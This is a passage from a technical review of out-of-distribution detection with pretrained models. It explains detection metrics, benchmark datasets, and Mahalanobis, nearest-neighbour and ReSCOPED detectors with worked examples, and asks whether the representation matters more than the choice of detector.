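# Detector choice and representation quality in out-of-distribution detection with large pretrained models

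## What out-of-distribution detection is, and what is claimed about detectors

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from the data used to train a machine-learning system. Inputs of the familiar kind are called in-distribution (ID). Detection is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes. A network that sorts photographs of food by dish will also label a selfie as a dish, often with high confidence. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* to describe the desired behaviour, which is to reject the picture or pass it to a person. Their other example is a self-driving car that hands control back to the driver when the scene is unlike anything in its training data.

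A detector assigns each input x a numerical score S(x) and rejects the input as OOD when S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold the operator chooses. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark for images, formulates the task this way. In this report, a higher score always means a more unusual input, though some papers use the opposite sign.

With large pretrained networks, the score depends on the features, which are the list of numbers the network converts an input into, and on the rule that measures how odd that list is. Many researchers now suspect that the features matter much more than the rule. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) test this directly in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*.

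### What counts as out-of-distribution

Data can shift in meaning or in appearance. A semantic shift introduces classes that were not in the training labels. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a bicycle in front of a system with no bicycle category. A covariate shift changes how the existing classes look, as when the same system has to work at night. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with cameras that help land aircraft, gives weather and a change of sensor as other causes. The two kinds of shift are separate, so an input can show both at once, as a bicycle at night would.

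Most research aims to detect new classes. Yang and colleagues argue that a good image classifier should still recognise a dog in a blurred or stylised picture, so a detector that rejects the picture works against the classifier. Zhang and colleagues accordingly count the blurred dog as ID. Medical applications can require the opposite. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts a photograph of a skin lesion as OOD if it has ink marks on it, because such marks degrade the classifier's performance, even though the lesion is still either malignant or benign. Flagging the same kind of change would therefore be correct on one benchmark and an error on another, so a ranking of detectors means little unless the reader knows which kind of shift they were meant to detect.

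Even then, the boundary can stay vague. Zhang and colleagues strictly define one distribution as OOD relative to another if some region holds arbitrarily close to all of its probability and practically none of the other's. Pictures of cars meet this definition relative to a dataset of animals, but gradual changes fit it badly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives the example of photographs that grow steadily brighter. The classifier's accuracy falls, but most of its answers remain right for a good while, and there is no natural point at which the photographs become OOD. Anthony and colleagues add that nobody can fix an absolute boundary in advance, since that would require a perfect OOD detector. In practice, researchers set the boundary by choosing one dataset as ID and others as OOD.

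Those choices also determine how hard the task is. Near-OOD data closely resemble the ID data, while far-OOD data hardly resemble them at all. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) gives the example of a model trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of animals, plants, vehicles and household objects. For that model, digits from house numbers are far-OOD, and photographs from CIFAR-10, a related collection that includes cats, ships and trucks, are near-OOD.

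"Near" and "far" do not mean the same thing on every benchmark. For the CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues sort OOD sets into near and far by what the images show. That was too ambiguous for ImageNet, with its thousand varied classes, so there they sorted the sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Explaining a low score on a near-OOD set for ImageNet by the nearness of the data would therefore be circular, because the set was labeled near for being hard.

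### Backbones, frozen features and fine-tuning

A backbone is a network, trained on a very large set of images or text, that turns an input into a vector of features. Image backbones are now mostly Vision Transformers, which cut a picture into patches and summarize the whole picture in one designated vector. Language models produce a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), and averaging these vectors is a common way to get one for a sentence. Barkley and colleagues use both methods. For the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open language model, the averaged vector has 2,560 entries.

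A frozen representation is the output of a backbone whose pretrained weights are left unchanged. Fine-tuning continues training the backbone on the ID task, which changes its features. For example, Fort and colleagues take a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled image collection, and retrain all of its weights to classify CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 before fitting a detector. This requires class labels and a separate copy of the model for each task. With a frozen backbone, one can use the same model for every task and fit a label-free detector, meaning one fitted to the vectors the backbone produces from unlabelled ID examples.

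"In-distribution" here refers to the data used to fit the detector, not the data used to train the backbone. With a frozen backbone, an OOD input is one that differs from the examples used to fit the detector, whether or not the backbone's training data included similar inputs. A backbone pretrained on a large web scrape may well have been trained on images like those in both the ID and OOD sets. Anthony and colleagues excluded such backbones from their experiments because the pretraining data probably included the public datasets they wanted to test on.

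Detectors on frozen features fall into two broad families. A global detector describes all the ID vectors with a single summary, such as one mean and covariance. A local detector uses the structure around the point being tested, such as the distance to its nearest ID neighbours. The detector gap is the difference in performance between two detectors on the same representation and task.

### AUROC and FPR@95 on ten invented scores

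Suppose a detector gives five ID inputs the scores 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and five OOD inputs the scores 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. It usually scores OOD inputs higher than ID inputs, as it should, but not always.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with a tie counted as half. Suppose five OOD inputs score 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10, and each is compared with the same five ID inputs, making 25 pairs. The OOD input with score 4 scores higher than three ID inputs, those with 6 and 7 score higher than four each, and those with 9 and 10 score higher than all five. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, and the AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the 10 to 1,000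 would leave it at 0.84.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but an operator has to pick one. FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector accepts at least 95% of ID inputs (a 95% true positive rate). With only five ID inputs, the detector has to accept all five, so it accepts every input with a score up to 8. It therefore wrongly accepts three of the five OOD inputs (those scoring 4, 6 and 7), and FPR@95 is 3/5, or 60%.

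That calculation treats ID as the positive class. If OOD is the positive class instead, FPR@95 changes. The threshold must then catch at least 95% of the OOD inputs, which again means all five, so the detector flags every input that scores 4 or higher. It wrongly flags two of the five ID inputs (those scoring 5 and 8), so FPR@95 is 2/5, or 40%. The detector, its scores and its AUROC are the same in both cases.

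Papers differ on whether ID or OOD is the positive class. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), an early and influential paper, counts ID as positive, and so does *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). Zhang and colleagues count OOD as positive. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) warn that papers therefore report different metrics under the same name, and that some never state which class they mean. Even a stated convention can mislead. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, calls OOD positive but takes its FPR at the point where 95% of the ID data are correctly classified. Under that convention, the false positives would be the remaining ID inputs, so every detector would have an FPR of 5%. The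 reported figure only makes sense as the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses.

One version of FPR@95 can change while the other stays the same. If the highest ID score in the example drops from 8 to 5.5, AUROC rises from 0.84 to 0.92. The share of OOD inputs accepted as ID falls from 60% to 20%, because the threshold had been high only to accept that one ID input. The false-alarm version stays at 40%. FPR@95 depends heavily on a few extreme inputs, so a gap between two detectors can look large on it and modest on AUROC.

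The version that accepts 95% of ID data has a practical advantage for operators, because they can set the threshold using ID data alone, before seeing any OOD input. AUROC does not help them choose a threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that a high AUROC shows that good thresholds exist for one pair of datasets, while a deployed system needs a single threshold for all the inputs it receives.

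### The test sets that recur

The same few datasets appear in most of the evidence.

| Test set | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of 32×32 pixels in 10 classes, such as bird, ship and truck | ID, or near-OOD for CIFAR-100 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of the same size in 100 classes | ID, or near-OOD for CIFAR-10 |
| SVHN | Digits from street-view pictures of house numbers | Far-OOD for both CIFAR sets |
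| ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200 | Photographs in 1,000 classes, and a subset with 200 of them | ID |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 images in 980 categories from ImageNet-21K | Near-OOD for ImageNet |
| NINCO | 5,879 images in 64 classes, chosen to contain no ImageNet-1K object | Near-OOD for ImageNet |
| CLINC150 | Short requests to a virtual assistant, grouped by what the user wants, plus requests that fit no group | ID and OOD |
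| SST | Sentences from film reviews | ID, with text from other collections as OOD |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from one larger collection, so their pictures differ in subject but barely in style. SVHN differs from both in subject and style. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) uses all three to get a near and a far task on identical features. The language datasets offer a similar contrast. In CLINC150, the OOD requests are the same kind of text as the ID requests and only the intent is new, whereas the SST task draws on other collections, so subject, style and length can all change.

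Many of the images that SSB-hard counts as OOD contain objects from ImageNet classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from SSB-hard and, excluding unclear cases, found an object from one of the thousand ImageNet classes in 41.6% of them. Some SSB-hard categories are narrower versions of ImageNet classes (rainbow lorikeet is a kind of lorikeet), and in other images the ImageNet object is in the background. A detector that treats these images as ID gets a lower score. If it scored them like any other ID image and were otherwise perfect, its AUROC with ImageNet-1K as ID would be about 0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5 = 0.79. The problem should be smaller with ImageNet-200 as ID, since objects from the other 800 classes are then OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to address this problem and checked every image in it themselves.

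### Three versions of the claim

"The representation matters more than the detector" can mean at least three things, in rising order of strength:

- (a) Better representations improve every detector.
- (b) The detector gap shrinks as backbones grow.
- (c) Detector choice stops mattering.

Evidence for one of these versions is not evidence for the next. Version (a) is true by definition if "better" just means "gives higher OOD scores", so representation quality has to be judged by something else, such as the number of parameters or accuracy on another task. Suppose that a representation is better in that sense when the backbone is larger, and that a larger backbone raises one detector's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.85 and another's from 0.75 to 0.92. Both detectors improve, which is consistent with (a), but the gap between them grows from 0.05 to 0.07, so (b) is false.

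The gap between detectors can also shrink partly because of the scale of measurement. AUROC stops at 1, so two detectors that both approach 1 must also approach each other. Suppose two detectors improve from 0.90 and 0.95 to 0.99 and 0.995. The gap drops from 0.05 to 0.005, so (b) holds. But the weaker detector still puts twice as many pairs in the wrong order as the stronger one, which may matter to an operator who screens millions of inputs. Results on hard test sets, where detectors stay well below 1, are therefore much better evidence for (b) than results on easy ones.

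Version (c) is a stronger claim still. It covers all reasonable detectors, so a single one that lags on a large backbone would be a counterexample, and a typical experiment compares only two or three. It also has to hold on each task, not just on average. If one detector scores 0.95 and 0.80 on two tasks and another scores 0.80 and 0.95, their averages are identical, but the choice between them matters to anyone who has only one of those tasks to solve. Detectors can also perform equally well because they all fail. If two detectors both score 0.5 on some shift, there is no gap between them because neither can detect it. In that case (c) is true of the detectors tested, but the operator needs a different representation.

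## How global and local detectors read the same features

Suppose an operator runs n ID examples through a frozen backbone and gets n vectors, each with m entries. Every detector below starts from these vectors, but each keeps different information from them. A global detector computes their mean and covariance, after which the operator can delete the vectors. A nearest-neighbour detector keeps the vectors themselves. ReSCOPED, the local detector that Barkley and colleagues compare with Mahalanobis distance, uses them to train a small network.

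### One mean and one covariance

Fitting the label-free Mahalanobis detector means computing two averages over the ID vectors. One is the mean vector μ. The other is the covariance Σ, the average of (z − μ)(z − μ)ᵀ, which is an m × m table of how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. A new vector z then gets the score

S(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ (Σ + ρI)⁻¹ (z − μ)

where I is the identity matrix and ρ is a small constant, the ridge, which Barkley and colleagues set to 0.0001.

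The formula is easier to follow on rotated axes, chosen so that the ID features are uncorrelated. If yᵢ is the deviation of z from the mean along direction i, and vᵢ is the ID variance along it, then

S(z) = y₁²/(v₁ + ρ) + y₂²/(v₂ + ρ) + … + yₘ²/(vₘ + ρ)

A deviation raises the score more along directions in which ID data vary little. A deviation of 1 adds about 99 to the score along a direction with variance 0.01, but only 0.01 along a direction with variance 100.

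The ridge is there because some variances can be zero. Features from the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 have 2,560 entries, so with 2,560 ID examples or fewer, there is at least one direction along which the examples do not vary, and computing the score would require dividing by zero. The ridge limits the weight of any direction to 1/ρ, or 10,000, which is still large enough that a deviation of only 0.1 along a zero-variance direction adds 100 to the score.

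Without the ridge, the average score of the ID examples is exactly m. A typical ID input to the Qwen3 detector therefore scores around 2,560. A score near 0 would be very unusual, even though the detector ranks it as the most normal.

Scoring an input takes one pass through the backbone and about m² multiplications. For Qwen3, m² is 6.6 million, which is negligible compared with the computation in the backbone pass.

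In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) proposed this detector as the "marginal Mahalanobis distance". They found that the directions that matter most for detection differ from those useful for classification. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the nine directions with the most variance classified images with 94.1% accuracy, while the other 503 reached only 20.5%. Yet those 503 directions detected SVHN digits as well as all 512 did. These low-variance directions influence the detector's score because it divides by the variance along each direction.

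### What class labels add

The older and better-known version uses labels. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute a mean μ_c for each class c. They then compute a single covariance shared by all classes, from each example's deviation from its own class mean. The score is the smallest Mahalanobis distance to any class mean:

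S(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The argument for modelling each class as a Gaussian with the same covariance is that the probability of each class given the features then has the same formula as the softmax layer at the end of a classifier. A trained classifier's features might therefore be distributed this way.

In practice, features often don't fit the Mahalanobis detector's assumption that every class is Gaussian with the same covariance. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the features of each class for normality, and they failed. Kamoi and Kobayashi note that classifier features tend to spread outwards from the origin in a different direction for each class, so no shared covariance can fit them. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace the detector's uneven results across models to large variations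 in feature vector length, another sign that the Gaussian assumption is badly wrong.

The name "Mahalanobis" can also refer to a fuller method that builds on this formula. Lee and colleagues add a small perturbation to the input and combine scores from several layers of the network, with weights fitted on validation data. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, these additions raise the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.991.

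*Relative* Mahalanobis distance subtracts the label-free score from the class-based one. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, define it as

S(z) = min over c of [MD_c(z) − MD₀(z)]

where MD_c is the distance to class c with the shared covariance, and MD₀ is the distance to the overall mean with the overall covariance. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, the difference is a log-likelihood ratio between a Gaussian for one class and a Gaussian for all the data. The method needs labels, because with a single class the two terms are identical and every input scores 0.

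Ren and colleagues show the purpose of the subtraction with a simulation in 1,024 dimensions. Two ID classes have means of −1 and +1 along the first dimension, and the OOD data have means of −3 and +3. Every dimension has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the other 1,023 dimensions have the same distribution for ID and OOD data. The class-conditional distance reaches an AUROC of only 0.83, even though the OOD means are 2 units, or eight standard deviations, from the nearest class mean.

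A shift of eight standard deviations adds 8² = 64 to the score. For ID points, the sum over 1,024 dimensions averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so random variation in the uninformative dimensions hides much of the difference. Subtracting MD₀ cancels those dimensions almost exactly. ID scores then cluster around 0 and OOD scores around 56, and the AUROC rises to 1.

Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in real features. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the two datasets differed in the 120 directions with the most variance and looked alike in the rest. This seems to conflict with Kamoi and Kobayashi's result, but their OOD data were house numbers, which differ from CIFAR-10 in style as well as subject. Low-variance directions can help detect one shift and add only noise for another. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and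 Kajdanowicz, 2026) removed directions one after another and found that the backbone also matters, since some backbones need only a few high-variance directions for good detection while others need most of them.

### Distances to neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector has almost nothing to fit. Sun and colleagues scale every ID vector to length 1 and store it. For a new input, they scale its vector in the same way, compute its Euclidean distance to every stored vector, and use the k-th smallest distance, r_k(z), as the score. They tried values of k from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

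This score doubles as a rough estimate of density. If k of the n stored vectors lie within distance r_k of z, the density there is about

p(z) ≈ k / (n · c · r_k^(m−1))

where c is a constant. The exponent is m − 1 because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. Ranking inputs by r_k is thus the same as ranking them by estimated density, lowest first, with no assumption about the shape of the ID data. Sun and colleagues prove that this matches the best possible decision rule under the estimated density, provided that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the regions where ID data are rare. Real OOD data are seldom so obliging.

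Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Back to the Basics*, average the distances to all K nearest neighbours instead of using only the K-th distance. They use cosine distance, which picks the same neighbours as Euclidean distance on vectors of length 1. Sun and colleagues compared the K-th distance with the average and found that the choice made little difference.

The main practical burden of the nearest-neighbor detector is storing the training vectors. ImageNet has about a thousand images in each of its thousand classes, and Sun and colleagues' network turns each image into 2,048 numbers, so the full list has around two billion entries. They found that a random 1% of the vectors works about as well if k is reduced from 1,000 to 10. This cut the time per image from 10.3 milliseconds to 7.0, no longer than detectors that use only the classifier's output. Class-conditional Mahalanobis took 35.8 milliseconds,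 but it compares each image with a thousand class means, while the label-free version uses only one mean.

### A point between two clusters

Global and local detectors can give very different results on the same features. In a hypothetical example with a single feature, the ID data form two equal clusters, centred at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, and an OOD input has the value 0.

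The ID data has an overall mean of 0 and a variance of 3² + 0.3² = 9.09. Label-free Mahalanobis gives the OOD input a score of 0²/9.09 = 0, the most typical score possible, and gives an ID input at the centre of a cluster a score of 9/9.09 = 0.99. Every ID input is scored as more unusual than the OOD input, so the AUROC is 0, which is worse than guessing.

Distance to the nearest neighbours easily separates the OOD input from ID inputs. Most ID points are about 3 away from the OOD input. With 1,000 ID examples, the tenth-nearest is still about 2.3 away, whereas an ID input at the centre of a cluster has its tenth neighbour less than 0.01 away. These distances are raw because scaling a single number to length 1 would leave only its sign. The AUROC is 1, and the detector gap is as large as it can be.

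Suppose the backbone also provides a second feature, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 on ID data and a value of 5 on the OOD input. This feature adds 5²/0.09 ≈ 278 to the OOD input's label-free Mahalanobis score, while ID inputs score 2 on average and rarely exceed 12. Both detectors now catch the OOD input, so the gap between them disappears.

| Detector | ID input at 3, one feature | OOD input at 0, one feature | OOD input at (0, 5), two features |
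|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free Mahalanobis | 0.99 | 0 | 278 |
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis | 0 | 100 | 378 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | −0.99 | 100 | 100 |
| Tenth-nearest neighbour of 1,000 | under 0.01 | about 2.3 | about 5.1 |

The two clusters are as far from Gaussian as before, and the single covariance still describes the first feature badly. Mahalanobis succeeds because the OOD input now also deviates along a direction where ID data hardly vary. A richer representation can therefore close the gap without making the ID data more Gaussian. Barkley and colleagues describe something like this in larger backbones, where OOD inputs move outwards even as the ID data spread out. The new feature helps because its ID variance is low. If its ID standard deviation had been 5, it would have added only 1 to the Mahalanobis score.

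The class-based scores in the table assume that each cluster is a labelled class. With these labels, the first feature is enough to solve the problem, because the OOD input is ten standard deviations from either class mean. In this example, a better backbone is another way to solve the same problem.

The second feature does not affect the relative Mahalanobis score. It has the same distribution in both classes, so the subtraction removes it, just as it removes the noise in Ren and colleagues' simulation. An OOD input at (3, 5) would get a relative score of −0.99, the same as an ordinary ID input, while label-free Mahalanobis would give it 279. This may be why Kuan and Mueller found that relative Mahalanobis performed much worse than plain Mahalanobis on one dataset pair, with Roman numerals as ID and ordinary digits as OOD.

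### Why the most probable input can be unusual

ReSCOPED is based on the idea of typicality. In high dimensions, a distribution's samples lie far from its densest point. For a Gaussian with 2,560 independent features of variance 1, the density is highest at the mean, but the region near the mean has so little volume that almost no samples land there. Each feature adds 1 on average to the squared distance from the mean, so samples form a thin shell at a distance of about √2,560 ≈ 50.6, with nearly all of them between 48 and 53.

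In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) used typicality to explain why a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to its own training images, yet never generates anything that looks like a house number. A detector that rejects low-likelihood inputs would accept the house numbers.

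Their remedy is to reject inputs whose likelihood is unusual in either direction. They compute the average of −log p(x) over a batch of inputs, where p is the model's density, and compare it with its expected value, the entropy. The batch is typical if the two differ by no more than a small ε. For one input and a Gaussian with variance σ² in each of m dimensions, the condition becomes

½ |m − ‖x − μ‖²/σ²| ≤ ε

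which describes a shell of radius σ√m. The second term inside the bars is a Mahalanobis distance, so for Gaussian data this is a Mahalanobis detector that also rejects scores that are too low.

Information theory defines typicality for long sequences of independent samples, so applying it to single inputs is questionable. Nalisnick and colleagues reply that the many dimensions of one input can serve as the sequence when the features are independent. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that constructing such a sequence from real data may be too difficult with finite samples and imperfect models. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) acknowledges criticism of the theory but points to good benchmark results for a related measure, the slope of the log-density.

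### ReSCOPED

Slope is also one of the two parts of the statistic in ReSCOPED. The statistic comes from *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), which applied it to images and to data from simulated robots. ReSCOPED applies it to frozen features in five steps.

1. Train a denoiser. Add Gaussian noise of varying strength σ to the ID vectors and train a network D to recover the originals. This is a diffusion model, and it needs no labels. The network has about 8 million parameters, and training takes two minutes on one GPU.
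2. For a new vector z, compute s(z) = (D(z, σ) − z)/σ². The denoiser moves a vector towards regions where ID data are denser, so s approximates the slope of the log-density. (The diffusion literature calls s the "score", which is unrelated to a detector's score.)
3. Compute the curvature κ(z) = −Tr(∇s(z)). Here ∇s, the Jacobian, is the m × m table of how each entry of s changes with each feature, and the trace Tr is the sum of its diagonal.
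4. Compute the ratio T(z) = ‖s(z)‖²/κ(z), with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero.
5. Compute T for the ID training vectors and fit a smooth one-dimensional density h to the results, by placing a small bell curve on each value. The final score is S(z) = −log h(T(z)).

Computing the whole Jacobian would be slow, so the third step uses Hutchinson's estimate. This method draws a random vector q whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, then computes qᵀ(∇s)q. Each diagonal entry of the Jacobian is multiplied by 1, since (±1)² = 1, and the other entries are multiplied by products that average to 0. On average, the result equals the sum of the diagonal entries. Computing it requires a single Jacobian–vector product, which takes about as much compute as one more pass through the denoiser.

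The ratio of slope to curvature, T, is based on a statistical identity. Under standard conditions, the average of ‖s‖² over samples from a distribution equals the average of κ. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ² in every direction, T is ‖x‖²/(mσ²), which is close to 1 on the shell where samples lie and 0 at the mean. T need not be close to 1 for samples from other distributions, because the identity applies to averages and not single points. Barkley and colleagues found that raw values of T are not always comparable between datasets, so the last step compares T with its values on ID data.

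ReSCOPED uses one noise level, a little under 0.1, for every task. Barkley and colleagues picked it by testing SVHN against CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The detector is still label-free, but its design used one OOD comparison, and that pair of datasets is also among the tasks they report. SCOPED's noise levels came from ID data alone.

ReSCOPED's reported computation is two forward passes and one Jacobian–vector product, compared with one forward pass for Mahalanobis. This count overstates how much computation ReSCOPED needs, because one of its passes goes through a network of only 8 million parameters, while the other goes through a backbone that may have billions. On Qwen3's 2,560 features, the extra computation takes 5.4 milliseconds on an NVIDIA 4090.

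In the two-cluster example, ReSCOPED would miss an OOD input at the exact midpoint that the nearest neighbours detect. The slope there is 0 by symmetry, so T is 0. With one feature, T is also 0 at the centre of each cluster, where the slope is also 0, and 0 is a very common value among ID inputs. The curvature at the midpoint is negative because the density is at the bottom of a valley. Curvature is guaranteed to be non-negative only for log-concave densities, which have a single peak and no valleys. Slightly away from the midpoint, at 0.05 with noise of 0.1, the exact density gives T ≈ −4.7, far from the value for any ID input. With many features, the midpoint would also stand out, since ID values of T then tend to stay well above 0.

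These figures assume a perfect denoiser. A real one is trained on almost no examples in the valley at such a low noise level, so its output there is an extrapolation. To handle the uncertain sign of the ratio, SCOPED multiplies T by the sign of the sum of the entries of s, which raised the average AUROC on images from 0.81 to 0.84. The published formula for ReSCOPED does not include this factor.

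### A derivation for Gaussian features

ReSCOPED and label-free Mahalanobis look like entirely different calculations. On Gaussian features they turn out to be close relatives. Suppose the ID vectors follow a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Adding noise of variance σ² gives another Gaussian, with the same mean and covariance Σ + σ²I. Write A = (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹ and d = z − μ. For a perfectly trained denoiser:

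- The log-density is −½ dᵀAd plus a constant, so its slope is s = −Ad.
- The Jacobian of s is −A everywhere, so the curvature is κ = Tr(A).
- The squared slope is ‖s‖² = dᵀA²d, so T = dᵀA²d / Tr(A).

Mahalanobis distance with a ridge of σ² is dᵀAd. T and Mahalanobis distance both sum squared deviations along the same directions, but they weight them differently. Mahalanobis distance divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction plus σ². T divides it by the square of that sum, then divides the total by a number that is the same for every input. T therefore depends even more on the low-variance directions.

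If all directions have the same variance, T is Mahalanobis distance times a constant, so the two rank inputs identically. If the variances differ, the rankings can reverse. For example, suppose two independent features have ID variances of 1 and 0.04, and the noise variance is 0.01. Input P deviates by 4 in the first feature, or four standard deviations. Input Q deviates by 0.6 in the second, or three standard deviations.

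| | Mahalanobis distance | T |
|---|---|---|
| Average ID input | 2 | 0.81 |
| P, four standard deviations off in the wide direction | 16 | 0.75 |
| Q, three standard deviations off in the narrow direction | 9 | 6.9 |

Mahalanobis ranks P as more anomalous than Q, but under T, P is close to the average ID input and only Q stands out. The two detectors should therefore give similar rankings on Gaussian features when OOD inputs deviate in narrow directions, or very far in many directions, though this isn't guaranteed. When the shift lies mainly in the wide directions, as Ren and colleagues found with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, Gaussian features would put ReSCOPED at a disadvantage.

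The detectors also differ because the density step flags unusually low values of T as well as high ones. In the earlier example of 2,560 independent features with variance 1, an input halfway between the mean and the shell has a T of about 0.25. ID values stay within about 0.1 of 1, so ReSCOPED flags the input. Its Mahalanobis distance is 640, compared with about 2,560 for ID inputs, so the Mahalanobis detector scores it as more normal than any of them.

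## Benchmark comparisons that first pointed to the representation

By 2021, researchers had proposed many detectors and reported each as the best so far, usually after testing it on a few dataset pairs they had chosen themselves. Benchmarks over the next few years cast doubt on these reports. Detector rankings changed from one dataset pair to the next, while a better pretrained backbone often improved every detector applied to it. The claim about representations comes from these pre-2025 studies, which are now of historical interest because they used small backbones and mostly fine-tuned them.

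### Rankings that changed with the data

In *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues compared four detectors on identical networks. They trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN and used other image collections as OOD data, for a total of 16 dataset pairs. Two of the detectors use only the classifier's output. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) counts an input as unusual if the classifier's highest class probability is low, and ODIN does the same after rescaling the probabilities. The other two, class-conditional Mahalanobis and POD, measure distances between features. POD compares the input with 20 stored images from each class.

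No detector beat another on all 16 dataset pairs. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, Mahalanobis beat ODIN at detecting house numbers (AUROC 0.88 against 0.81) but lost at detecting CIFAR-10 images (0.75 against 0.79). Overall, it won on 12 of the 16 pairs.

With a tenth of the training data, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on only 3 pairs. Tajwar and colleagues blame the covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate. However, they also trained the networks on the smaller datasets, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79% to 37%. The features and the covariance estimate both got worse, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

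Two toy datasets in the plane show that neither confidence-based nor distance-based detectors can always win. In the first, the OOD points are far from both the ID points and the classifier's decision boundary. The classifier is very confident about them, so maximum softmax probability (MSP) has an AUROC of 0, while the distance to the nearest ID point has an AUROC of 1. In the second, the OOD points are close to the boundary and to a few stray ID points. MSP has an AUROC of 1 on this dataset, and the distance has 0.325.

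Zhang and colleagues also found no overall winner among about 40 methods. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours had the highest AUROC of any detector applied to an ordinary trained classifier, at 0.91, while ASH, which edits the network's activations before scoring, had 0.75. On near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, ASH was the best of these detectors at 0.78, nearest neighbours had 0.71, and class-conditional Mahalanobis had 0.55, barely better than chance. The main results use a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K, so the reversal could be due to the data or the network. Either way, the choice of detector clearly mattered on these backbones.

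### Gains from pretrained backbones

Fort and colleagues used only two detectors, MSP and class-conditional Mahalanobis, and changed the backbone. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the best earlier system had an AUROC of about 0.85. A Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 reached 0.96 with Mahalanobis. Even MSP, a very simple detector, reached 0.92 with the new backbone, about 0.07 above the earlier best.

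The network had little room left to improve. Fort and colleagues scored about 0.96 when they tried to tell the two datasets apart by eye, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set. Some of the network's remaining errors came from faults in the data, such as a fox labelled as a cat.

| Backbone, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | MSP | Detector gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, 50 layers | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
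| BiT, 101 layers and three times as wide | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Vision Transformer on top of a ResNet-50 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

BiT is a family of ResNets, and MLP-Mixer is a network with no convolutions or attention. All five backbones had the same pretraining data. The two BiT networks are the only pair that differ mainly in size. Both detectors did better on the larger network, as version (a) of the claim predicts, but the gap between the detectors grew, contrary to version (b). With the datasets swapped, the gap was about 0.10 on the smaller BiT and 0.09 on the larger.

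A test on bacterial DNA gave a similar result. The task was to flag sequences from classes of bacteria that were unknown when the classifier was trained. On an older convolutional network, Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 0.65 and MSP had 0.66. Both detectors improved on a pretrained transformer, Mahalanobis to 0.77 and MSP to 0.74.

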